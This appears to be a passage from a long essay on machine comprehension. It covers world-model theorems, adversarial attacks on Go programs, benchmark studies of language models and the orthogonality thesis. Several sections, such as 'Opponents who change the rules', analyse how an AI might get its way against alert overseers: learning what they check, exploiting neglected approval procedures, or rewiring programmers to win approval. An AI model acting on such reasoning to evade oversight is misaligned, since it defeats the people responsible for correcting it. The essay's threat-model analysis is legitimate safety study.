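1. Suppose that in some state of the system, a regulator that achieves the lowest possible entropy sometimes takes an action leading to outcome A and sometimes one leading to outcome B.
2. It could shift towards whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall. That would make the outcomes more predictable, so the entropy was not at its lowest after all.
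3. So all the actions it takes in a given state lead to the same outcome, and a designer can delete all but one of them without loss.
4. What remains is a rule that assigns one action to each state.

Conant and Ashby called this rule a model of the system because it makes the regulator's actions follow the system's states. They admitted that some equally successful regulators are not models, but dismissed those as unnecessarily complex.

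But almost anything counts as a model in this sense, including a rule that assigns the same action to every state. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the theorem's original paper might have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He pointed out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so it has nothing to work out, and a device that merely repeated its input would count as a model.

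Low entropy is also an odd measure of success. A reader who commented on Wentworth's post imagined a town whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Suppose that one regulator gets the streets clean on 70 percent of days, for an entropy of about 0.88 bits. Another does nothing and the streets are filthy every day, for an entropy of zero, so the second counts as the "good" regulator. Another reader replied, correctly, that Conant and Ashby had said openly what they meant by success. But we can learn little about skill from a theorem that defines success this way.

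In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a weaker version of the slogan. An observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as information comes in. These beliefs may be trivial. The theorem applies to a detective whose beliefs change with every witness, but also to a doorstop, which an observer can credit with the unchanging belief that the door is where it should be. Virgo and colleagues advise against taking the doorstop's beliefs seriously.

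Wentworth's own repair is more useful, because it identifies conditions under which a regulator must contain a real model. Suppose a civil servant reads a long file on Monday but can keep only a page of notes, and learns on Friday which question the minister wants answered. If the minister asks the same question every week, the notes need only contain that answer. But if the question could be almost anything, so that any difference in what the file reveals might change the best advice, the notes must contain everything the file reveals about the subject and, if space is scarce, nothing else. Wentworth proved that the stored information must then be equivalent to the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign to the state of the world after reading the file. He assumes that decisions are optimal, that information arrives in stages, that storage space is scarce, and that the later information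 can select from a wide enough range of problems.

### What the world-model theorems prove

Two theorems from Google DeepMind also start from skill across a wide range of problems. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved the first, that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. This model represents which things affect which others, so the agent can use it to predict what happens when somebody intervenes.

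One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. She can't experiment on them, so to make good decisions from the start she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The proof relies on finding the points at which an agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose operating on a patient is worth 3 points more than not operating if the ward used drug A, and 1 point less if it used drug B. A doctor who knows only that the chance of drug A is *q* should operate when 3*q* is greater than 1 − *q*, or when *q* is above one quarter. An observer who sees only her decisions can find that threshold and infer that one effect is three times the size of the other. With enough different mixtures of changes, an observer can recover the entire causal model in almost every environment. If the decisions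 are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model is slightly inaccurate.

Richens and Everitt concluded that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they meant learning a causal model. Their result challenges Dennett's idea of competence without comprehension, but it rests on demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in its environment, and it is told which change has occurred. Its decisions must also leave the environment unchanged, as when a program labels photographs. This last condition excludes a system that persuades an overseer, since persuasion changes the environment, but Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this assumption.

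The second theorem does cover agents that act on the world. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) considered an environment with finitely many states, where the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, always sees which state it is in, and has at least two actions to choose from. Each goal it receives is a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have.

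Richens and colleagues then showed how to infer the environment's probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 70 percent of the time, and the robot is given two ways to succeed. It can press a left-hand button and then have the door open at most *k* times in its next 100 pushes, or press a right-hand button and then have the door open more than *k* times. A competent robot presses the right-hand button when *k* is small and the left-hand one when *k* is large. It switches at around *k* = 70, so somebody who has never touched the door or looked inside the robot can estimate the probability from its choices.

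If *P* is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the estimate recovered in this way, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent achieves at least 80 percent of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.2) and a transition happens half the time, the error is at most √(0.5 / (10 × 0.8)) = 0.25 at depth 11 and √(0.5 / (1,000 × 0.8)) = 0.025 at depth 1,001. Increasing the depth about a hundredfold therefore reduces the maximum error tenfold. For a rare event, the maximum error is larger relative to the event's probability.

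| Goal depth | Largest error for an event with a 50 percent chance | Largest error for an event with a 1 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 25 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| 1,001 | 2.5 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |

An error of five percentage points could make an event with a 1 percent chance look impossible. The theorem is therefore consistent with an agent being good at eleven-step plans but having learned nothing about rare events, such as an unannounced audit. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents need not learn improbable transitions.

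They also proved that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals, so a world model is necessary only when goals take several steps. If each goal is to bring about some state at the very next step, even an agent that always chooses the best action may reveal nothing about how likely that action is to work, because an action can be the best one available whether it works nearly always or hardly ever.

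The theorem's assumptions are stricter than necessary. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's premise. They still recovered accurate models from these agents, and the average error shrank with depth at about the rate the formula predicts. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version that requires only good average performance. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that an agent can't avoid learning its environment by choosing at random, provided that δ is below one half. Both papers also extended the theory to agents that see only part of their surroundings. Nayebi showed that such an agent's memory must distinguish any situations in which its tasks call for clearly different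 predictions.

### From a recoverable model to comprehension

These theorems show that an observer could work out a model of the environment from a capable agent's behaviour. On the internal-model account, comprehension requires the agent itself to have such a model. Anyone could reconstruct the Underground map from the answers of the traveller who memorised her journeys, even though she herself has only a list of them.

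Even a list of answers can satisfy the theorem. The proof does not use every goal of depth *n*, only about *n* bets like those about the door for each possible transition. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transitions. At a depth of about 1,000, that makes about two million bets, whose one-bit answers would fit in a quarter of a megabyte. An agent that only looked up these answers, along with a few hundred instructions for getting from one state to another, would have a "world model" in the theorem's sense.

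But such an agent would have an answer only to those particular bets. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Even if each step could go only two ways, ten steps would give 1,024 sequences, and since a goal may accept any selection of sequences, there would be 2^1024, or about 10^308, possible goals. As with Block's conversation machine, that is far too many to list, so an agent that can handle any of them needs something more compact. Wentworth's theorem describes what a sufficiently compact store of information would have to contain. An agent's ability to handle so many goals with limited memory is therefore a much better argument for an internal model than the fact that one can be recovered. The argument is not conclusive, because Wentworth assumes an agent that decides perfectly and stores no unnecessary information, and real systems do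 neither.

The theorems fit the ability account better, because they begin with the ability to pursue new goals. They also support part of what that account says about "what if" questions, since an agent that meets their conditions must know, at least roughly, what each of its actions would lead to. But Nayebi proved that such an agent need not know what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a system can enter a building through either of two doors, and each sets off the alarm half the time. It uses the left-hand door and the alarm rings. If one faulty sensor controls both doors, the alarm would also have rung at the other door, but if each door has its own sensor, it might not have. The probabilities for each door are the same in both cases, so an agent can know them perfectly and still not know whether the other door would have set off the alarm. People often ask what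 would have happened otherwise when they assign blame or work out why a plan failed, so an agent that could not answer would lack part of understanding on most versions of the ability account.

On the intrinsic account, the theorems don't show whether a machine comprehends anything. Searle held that people assign meaning to a computer's states from outside, and his claim is consistent with an observer recovering a model from a machine's choices. Virgo and colleagues nearly agree with him, saying that the model they attribute to a regulator belongs as much to the observer as to the system. Richens and colleagues say they draw no deeper conclusion about what an agent knows.

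### Bacteria, Go programs and grandmasters

Natural selection, one of Dennett's examples of competence without comprehension, regularly defeats the efforts of people who do comprehend. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics that chemists understand in detail, although neither the bacteria nor natural selection understands the drugs.

This isn't strategic superiority as defined here, because natural selection doesn't plan, predict or persuade. It still produces infections that resist treatment, because it tries enormous numbers of variants and most failures don't set it back. It also favours whatever leaves more offspring now, even if a temporary loss would bring a larger gain later. In that respect it resembles the short-sighted agents to which the 2025 theorem doesn't apply. An AI system could not easily use this method on its overseers, since they would notice thousands of attempts.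 But training is also a search by trial and error, and failures in training have little consequence. A system could therefore come out of training with very effective methods for getting its way, without representing anywhere why they work.

Something like this seems to have happened in Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, then the leading Go program. These attackers won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo running at superhuman strength. They won by luring it into serious blunders that a sound player would not make, rather than by playing Go well. The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs that the attackers had never trained against. Human experts could also learn it and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. The underlying weakness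 remained in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

By the Elo formula, the attackers' score of 97 percent corresponds to a lead of about 600 points over KataGo, a program stronger than any human. The attackers were not stronger players in general, so ratings do not measure a single quantity called strength. KataGo was better than people at the games people normally play, but it lost when an opponent could choose a different kind of game within the same rules.

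A flaw that survives retraining suggests that KataGo had learned to handle particular attacks but still lacked the idea that explains them all. However, an exploitable flaw does not prove that a player understands nothing. Bank managers who understand fraud well sometimes fall for a fraudster's phone call.

Evidence from chess points the other way. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a method to find concepts in the program that human players did not already have. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions. Schut and colleagues concluded that AlphaZero may hold knowledge that people lack but can grasp.

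Four players are too few to show how much a typical grandmaster would gain. The result does suggest that AlphaZero's skill is more than a collection of unrelated reactions, because a person could not have learned anything general from a few examples of those. It's weaker evidence that AlphaZero comprehends chess. The grandmasters may have supplied the understanding themselves, as the inventor of Velcro did when he got the idea from burrs that stuck to his dog. A burr has no concept of fastening. On the internal-model account, though, the case for comprehension is stronger for AlphaZero than for the burr, since the researchers found the concepts in the program's own workings.

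Both results can hold if comprehension is patchy. A program trained by playing games will tend to develop accurate internal concepts for the situations that decide those games, but it may have almost none for situations the games never tested. Nayebi likewise notes that his theorems don't guarantee that an agent will draw a distinction that none of its tasks require.

An AI's patchy comprehension helps its overseers if they find the gaps first. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by training an opponent against it. Overseers who control a system can likewise practise against copies of it as often as they like, which the system normally cannot do with its overseers.

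### Opponents who change the rules

A Go program can practise on exactly the contest it will later face, because the rules have stayed much the same for centuries and a losing player can't change them. But an AI's overseers can change the contest by requiring a second signature, moving the logs, replacing the administrator or turning the machine off, and they are most likely to do so just after something has gone wrong.

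Such changes make causal knowledge more important. Suppose a system has noticed that whenever the alarm rings, a guard arrives at the same moment. As long as nothing changes, it can plan without knowing whether the alarm summons the guard or the guard sets off the alarm. If the overseers disconnect the alarm, it needs to know which in order to predict whether the guard will still come. Richens and colleagues show that, in general, an agent can pursue any number of new goals in a fixed environment without knowing how the things it observes at one moment affect one another, but it can't cope with every change to the environment without that knowledge.

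Neither theorem fully covers an AI competing with its overseers. The 2025 theorem assumes that the environment never changes, and the 2024 theorem assumes that the agent's decisions do not affect it. Overseers change and react, so applying the theorems to them is an extrapolation. The extrapolation is reasonable because a task with opponents who react should require at least as much knowledge as one without them. A sceptic such as Landgrebe or Smith could accept this and add that nobody can learn a good enough model of people who keep changing. But then the theorems would count against the machine's superiority because, as Richens and colleagues point out, an agent has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks in a domain whose workings nobody can feasibly learn.

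A system that reliably gets its way against alert overseers probably needs a fairly accurate causal model of them, including what they check, whom they trust and how they react to surprises. On the internal-model account, a system that uses such a model comprehends its overseers. On the ability account, it comprehends them to a considerable degree, even if it could not explain itself or answer every counterfactual question. In an open contest, superiority without comprehension therefore lasts only until somebody makes a change that the system's tricks can't handle. The intrinsic account is the only one on which a machine could stay ahead indefinitely while comprehending nothing.

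The argument depends heavily on the word "reliably" and on the overseers. A system with one good trick and no grasp of why it works can still win once, which may be all it needs. A system also has to cope only with the changes its overseers actually make, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer kinds of change to have learned less about causes. If an organisation has used the same approval procedure for ten years and nobody reads the exception reports, a system could outmatch it with very little comprehension, for much the same reason that KataGo could beat people who played ordinary Go.

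## What tests of current AI systems show about comprehension

One clear counterexample would refute the claim that no machine can ever comprehend anything. But when every AI system in a study fails a test, the study shows only that those systems, at that time and under those conditions, lacked what the test measures.

What would count as a clear counterexample depends on the account of comprehension. Tests of behaviour could provide one under the ability account, and tests of a system's internals could do so under the internal-model account, but a follower of Searle can accept every result without changing their view.

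As of October 2026, the combination of comprehension and strategic superiority has not been realised. AI systems have out-persuaded skilled people in short conversations, but nobody has shown that one can reliably get its way against alert overseers. It is much less accurate to call comprehension alone unrealised. In March, the best systems made almost no progress in unfamiliar games with unexplained rules, but by September one of them was learning such games in fewer moves than a typical person. The evidence about what happens inside these systems is patchier.

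### Defining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It explained the scheme correctly, but when asked to write in it, the model chose words that did not rhyme. When asked about the result, it answered that the words did not rhyme. The researchers called such cases "potemkins", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

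Mancoridis and colleagues offer a theory of why exams work for people. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid or invalid, with *f*\* as the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake both when defining a haiku and when writing one. So an examiner needs only a few well-chosen questions, called a keystone, because any human interpretation that agrees with *f*\* on those questions agrees with it everywhere. A machine might misunderstand a concept in ways that no person does, and could then pass the keystone while its *f* differs from *f*\* elsewhere.

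Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they did as follows.

| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28 percent |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40 percent |
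| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40 percent |

The first rate is double the models' actual error rate on yes-or-no questions, because the researchers scaled it so that pure guessing would score 1. The models were right nearly three-quarters of the time, which is still poor given that they had just stated the correct definition.

It is less clear that no human would behave like this. Teachers often meet pupils who can recite a definition but can't use it. Mancoridis and colleagues argued from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes, which is convincing for rhymes but less so for game theory. They also tried a stricter keystone, a definition plus several correct applications, and found that results improved only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then got ten more questions right, and someone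 who is right 90 percent of the time would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time.

They also tested consistency by asking each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and then asking it separately which of the two it had produced. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. Two models that reason at length before they answer, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.03 and 0.04. So even then, not all language models were this inconsistent. But the reasoning models did no better than the others on a further test, in which each model wrote new questions, answered them and marked its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected the answer.

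On the ability account, these models partly grasped concepts that they could define almost perfectly. They all date from 2024 or the first weeks of 2025, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for the systems of late 2026.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The same month, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) made a broader claim in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles that they could make gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so five disks take 31 moves and eight take 255.

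The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They solved small puzzles, did worse on medium ones, and beyond some size solved none. Near that point they began to reason less, although they were well below their output limits. Supplying the solution method in the prompt hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

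Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, objected that the experiment measured the ability to write out long answers. Each move takes about ten tokens, the word fragments in which models write, so a full solution for 15 disks would need about 330,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the 15-disk solution, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there. Lawsen noticed that this is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the Apple group had marked the models wrong for failing to solve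 it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism.

The Apple group then revised the paper, dropping the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the tower puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before answers reached any length limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) describes a re-test with at most eight disks, in which none of the models' answers were cut short. Lawsen's objection about length therefore explains the failures on the largest puzzles but not where the failures began.

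Small errors that add up may explain more. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes 255 moves with probability *p*^255. At 99 percent accuracy per move that is about 8 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is about 77 percent. A slight improvement in accuracy per move therefore looks like a sudden improvement in reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports tests of this idea on a simpler task, in which models only had to carry out steps. DeepSeek-R1 completed over 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5, released that August, more than 2,100. The limit that stopped the earlier models at a hundred steps therefore does not apply to all language models.

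But slips don't explain the failures on the river puzzle. With only three pairs the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four, although it could solve a 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rarer on the web. If so, the model's skill depended on how often a puzzle appeared in its training data, as one would expect if it relied on a simpler substitute for comprehension. Familiarity may also explain Lawsen's best result, since many textbooks include a program for the Tower of Hanoi, which a model could reproduce from memory.

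Shojaee and colleagues did not let models use programs, and cited Searle's Chinese Room to show that somebody can use tools well without comprehending anything. Searle's argument doesn't support that choice, because if it is sound, it also applies to a machine that solves the puzzle step by step without tools.

### Games without instructions

A better test would use problems nobody has seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, has tried three times to build such a test. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on the first version in late 2024, and *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raised the question of whether the result showed intelligence in the model or a weakness in the test.

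The third version, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small games on a grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by experiment. The designers left out words, numbers and cultural symbols. Most of the games are private, and their mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones. This design comes close to meeting the ability account's requirements.

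Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them solved completely on their first attempt. So "Humans can solve 100 percent" does not mean a typical person solves every game. OpenAI later estimated from the playing logs that the average tester would have scored about 48 percent on the public games.

The score rewards efficient learning. If a capable human needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the level counts for

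(*h* / *a*)²,

up to a cap slightly above 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1 percent. The testers stop a run at about five times the human number, so any level that an AI finishes is worth at least roughly (1/5)² = 4 percent. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50 percent overall in March 2026, it had finished hardly any levels, even slowly.

| Model | Date | Score on the private games, standard harness |
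|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7 percent |

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with a second *harness*, the software around a model that shows it each position, keeps its records and passes on its moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model with this harness also used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, but now accepts that it doesn't on this test.

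#### The gap between the harnesses

The two harnesses differ in what they keep between moves. The standard one discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes in its visible reply. The second, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the private reasoning and condenses the history when it grows too long.

In July, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move, and that the harness discarded the oldest moves once the record grew long. Preserving the model's reasoning between moves and condensing the record raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

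So the extra 37 points for Astra come from memory, not from hints about the games. Some harnesses do contain hints. People who had seen some of the public games built strategies into a harness from Duke University, and in an earlier experiment it raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game but left it at 0 on another. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Chollet made the same distinction in his response to OpenAI. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use.

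Astra scored 96.7 percent on the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, far above its best result on the standard harness. Oddly, on the standard harness it scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2 percent) than with low effort (17.5 percent). Perhaps without private reasoning it reasoned in its visible notes, which that harness preserves, but ARC Prize did not test this.

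The higher figure is more informative about comprehension. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and anyone who lost every thought between moves would do badly at any game. The standard harness also tests the ability to decide what is worth writing down, and it gives every company's model the same conditions. It is the right choice for measuring progress, so the relevant rise is from 0.50 to 62.7 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a popular comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, in which the two models used different harnesses.

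The gap also casts doubt on the low scores from the spring, because some of what looked like an inability to learn was forgetting caused by the test itself. The score of 0.50 percent was therefore not good evidence that those models could comprehend almost nothing new.

#### Practice and its limits

High scores can also be misleading, because developers can generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two tests. While solving one of those puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which was not in the prompt.

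Developers built the later models after the format of the third test became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor on Witness, a separate private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. These results suggest that Opus 5 may have been trained on similar games, but they don't prove it.

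Some of the gain therefore probably comes from practice. But practice can't fully explain near-perfect play on private games with unfamiliar mechanics, unless those mechanics are more familiar than their designers think. People also do better on kinds of puzzles they have practised, and nobody takes this to show that they don't understand the puzzles.

A more serious limit, which ARC Prize stresses, is that the games are deterministic, with fixed rules and definite goals. Nothing in them resembles an overseer who notices a clever move and changes the rules. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

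### Looking inside

Astra kept notes on positions, rules and plans in a shorthand it made up for each game. In an experiment that let it run code, it wrote programs to model a maze and its moving guards, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. A system that plans from such a model and corrects it has much of what the internal-model account requires, although part of the model is written down outside the system. The case would be stronger if researchers secretly altered a note and Astra's next moves changed to match.

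In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello using only lists of moves, without showing it a board. They found a pattern of activity inside the network that corresponded to the position of the pieces, and when they changed the pattern, the network chose moves that suited the altered position. This is the kind of evidence the internal-model account requires, though only for one small and very orderly world.

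A study of planetary orbits went the other way. In 2025 Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, and his colleagues trained a network to predict how planets move in simulated solar systems. It did so very accurately. They then adapted it to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives that force as

*F* = *G m₁m₂ / r²*,

where *G* is a constant, *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. A network that had used this law to predict the orbits should have picked up the new task easily. Its predictions instead implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for different samples of solar systems.

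Johannes Kepler also predicted orbits well without knowing the law of force. The result shows that accurate prediction doesn't establish that a system has the model a physicist would use. It's weaker evidence about systems that have to do many different things. Richens and Everitt's theorem links causal knowledge to coping with changes, and this network had learned from a single task in which nothing ever interfered with the planets. Newton's law would have been more useful to a network that had to predict the effect of doubling a star's mass.

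The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, also in 2025, used findings of this kind to distinguish three levels of understanding in language models. At the lowest, a model has an internal feature that connects the different appearances of one thing. At the next, it tracks the current state of something, as the Othello network does. At the highest, it finds the principle that connects separate facts and no longer relies on storing each one. Small networks that learn clock arithmetic (where 9 plus 5 makes 2) can do this. They first memorise the sums they have seen, then with further training switch to a method that works for every sum. Beckmann and Queloz also stressed that a model often uses several mechanisms in parallel for the same task, some principled and some crude, which would explain how a system can define a rhyme scheme and then fail to rhyme.

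In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported that language models have internal states whose content they can put into words, called verbalizable representations, and that these work like a *global workspace*. The term comes from a theory of the human mind in which some information is available to speech, memory, planning and other processes at once. The finding is directly relevant to potemkins, where a model's definition did not guide its other answers. Content that many processes share is also less likely to be an isolated trick, and it meets Cao's requirement that something downstream use a representation. The finding does not settle whether the content is accurate. Some theorists hold that a global workspace is what makes a mind conscious, but Searle would reply that the Chinese Room could be described as sharing symbols in the same way.

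### Already here, merely competent, or strange

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued in a *Nature* comment in February 2026 that AI has already reached human-level intelligence. They pointed out that people don't have to be perfect, or good at everything, to count as generally intelligent, and that we infer intelligence in other people from what they do. They argued that current language models qualify by the same standard. Their argument depends on the ability account, or something close to it.

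The potemkin study identifies the weakness in this argument. We can infer a great deal from a person's exam results because we know roughly how people go wrong. Without similar knowledge of how a machine goes wrong, we need it to pass a much wider range of tests before we can safely draw the same conclusion. The case was weak when the *Nature* comment appeared, a month before the best models scored 0.50 percent on ARC-AGI-3, but it is considerably stronger now.

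Others regard every one of these successes as competence without comprehension. Rapaport, for example, thinks that chatbots only appear to understand. On the internal-model account, "competence without comprehension" means that the system gets its results from shortcuts. Researchers can check that claim for each system, and it looks right for the orbit network and wrong for the Othello one. People who hold the intrinsic account mean instead that nothing a program does could be comprehension, so the tests are irrelevant. Critics often move from the first meaning to the second when a new system passes the test that the last one failed.

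Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. Like Pinker, they tie intelligence to particular goals and environments, so a system can be far above people in one respect and far below them in another. They call human-like patterns of strength and weakness "familiar" and expect AI's to be "strange". Their view is about intelligence, but it fits the ability account best, because they judge a system by what it can do, however alien its methods.

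Engineers can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference but an image-recognition program mistakes one object for another. Critics took such errors as proof that the programs had learned nothing real, but other researchers found that the programs were responding consistently to features that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare the errors to optical illusions, which we don't treat as evidence that humans lack general intelligence. The same caution applies to successes. Models now beat the average person on IQ tests, and in people a high score may go with wider abilities, but there is no reason to assume that it does in a machine.

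This is the most accurate description of the evidence as a whole. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, could manage 31 moves of one puzzle but not 11 of another. But defenders of AI comprehension could misuse the idea to dismiss every error as mere strangeness. Chilson and Schwitzgebel claim only that an error or a small range of errors proves little *on its own*. A model that gets 40 percent of its examples wrong across dozens of concepts is making more than a small range of errors. Even a small range of errors counts against comprehension of the particular things the model gets wrong. A system may have great general intelligence and not understand rhyme, just as a brilliant person may not know how a bank approves a payment.

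## Whether a system that fully comprehends could still act against its overseers

Some writers doubt that a system could be dangerous if its understanding had no gaps, so that it grasped people, promises and suffering as well as it grasped chess. They argue that it would also see that harming people is wrong, or at least that nobody had asked for it. On this view, a machine might combine comprehension with strategic superiority, but it would be contradictory for such a machine to cause a catastrophe. Searle thought machines couldn't be malicious because they lack consciousness, whereas this argument relies on how much the machine understands.

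### A machine that misreads its instructions

The older version of the charge concerns instructions. In one well-known scenario, programmers tell a superintelligent machine to maximise human happiness, and it puts everybody on a dopamine drip. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, called such stories incoherent. He wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed that plan, so it is odd to attribute it to a superior intellect.

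Bill Hibbard had made a similar complaint in 2006 about an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that had learned to recognise smiling faces as a sign of happiness and ended up filling the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard objected that a machine able to take over a galaxy could surely tell a smiley from a human face.

Loosemore's own argument has four steps:

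1. A machine clever enough to be unstoppable must know that its reasoning can go wrong.
2. In the scenario, its programmers tell it that the dopamine plan is the result of just such an error.
3. It carries on anyway, which makes sense only if it treats its own conclusions as infallible.
4. So it knows that it is fallible and acts as if it were not, and no coherent superintelligence could tolerate that.

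He predicted that such a machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. In a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he claimed only that it would probably become safer.

The usual reply is that a machine may know exactly what its makers meant and not care. Suppose it is programmed to measure happiness by dopamine levels and to choose the plan that scores highest. When the programmers protest, it can accept that they wanted something else without changing any plan's score, just as a burglar can be told that burglary is wrong and still steal without contradicting himself. Step 3 is therefore false, because the machine can carry on without believing that it is infallible.

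The machine's makers have to write its goal in advance, with the understanding they have at the time. The machine will eventually understand them better than they understand themselves, but it will use that understanding to correct their mistakes only if the goal already directs it to.

Loosemore made a stronger argument about a safeguard that Yudkowsky had considered, in which the machine checks its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky worried that it might rewire their brains to make them approve. Loosemore asked why a machine that has to ask before acting would rewire anyone before asking. Rewiring the programmers would raise the score of a machine built to maximise approval, but it would break the rules of a machine that must ask before carrying out any plan. The danger depends on how the designers build the check, and a machine could understand its makers equally well under either design.

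Loosemore also thought that only machines built on rigid logic would behave like the nanny. He preferred systems in which many simple elements settle on an answer together, as in a brain, and cited the roughly seven billion people then alive as examples. Today's neural networks are closer to this kind of system, and they usually grasp the ordinary meaning of an instruction. But many people understand what others want and harm them anyway.

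### The orthogonality thesis

This reply to Loosemore assumes that what a system understands does not determine its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the general claim the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and maximising the number of paperclips.

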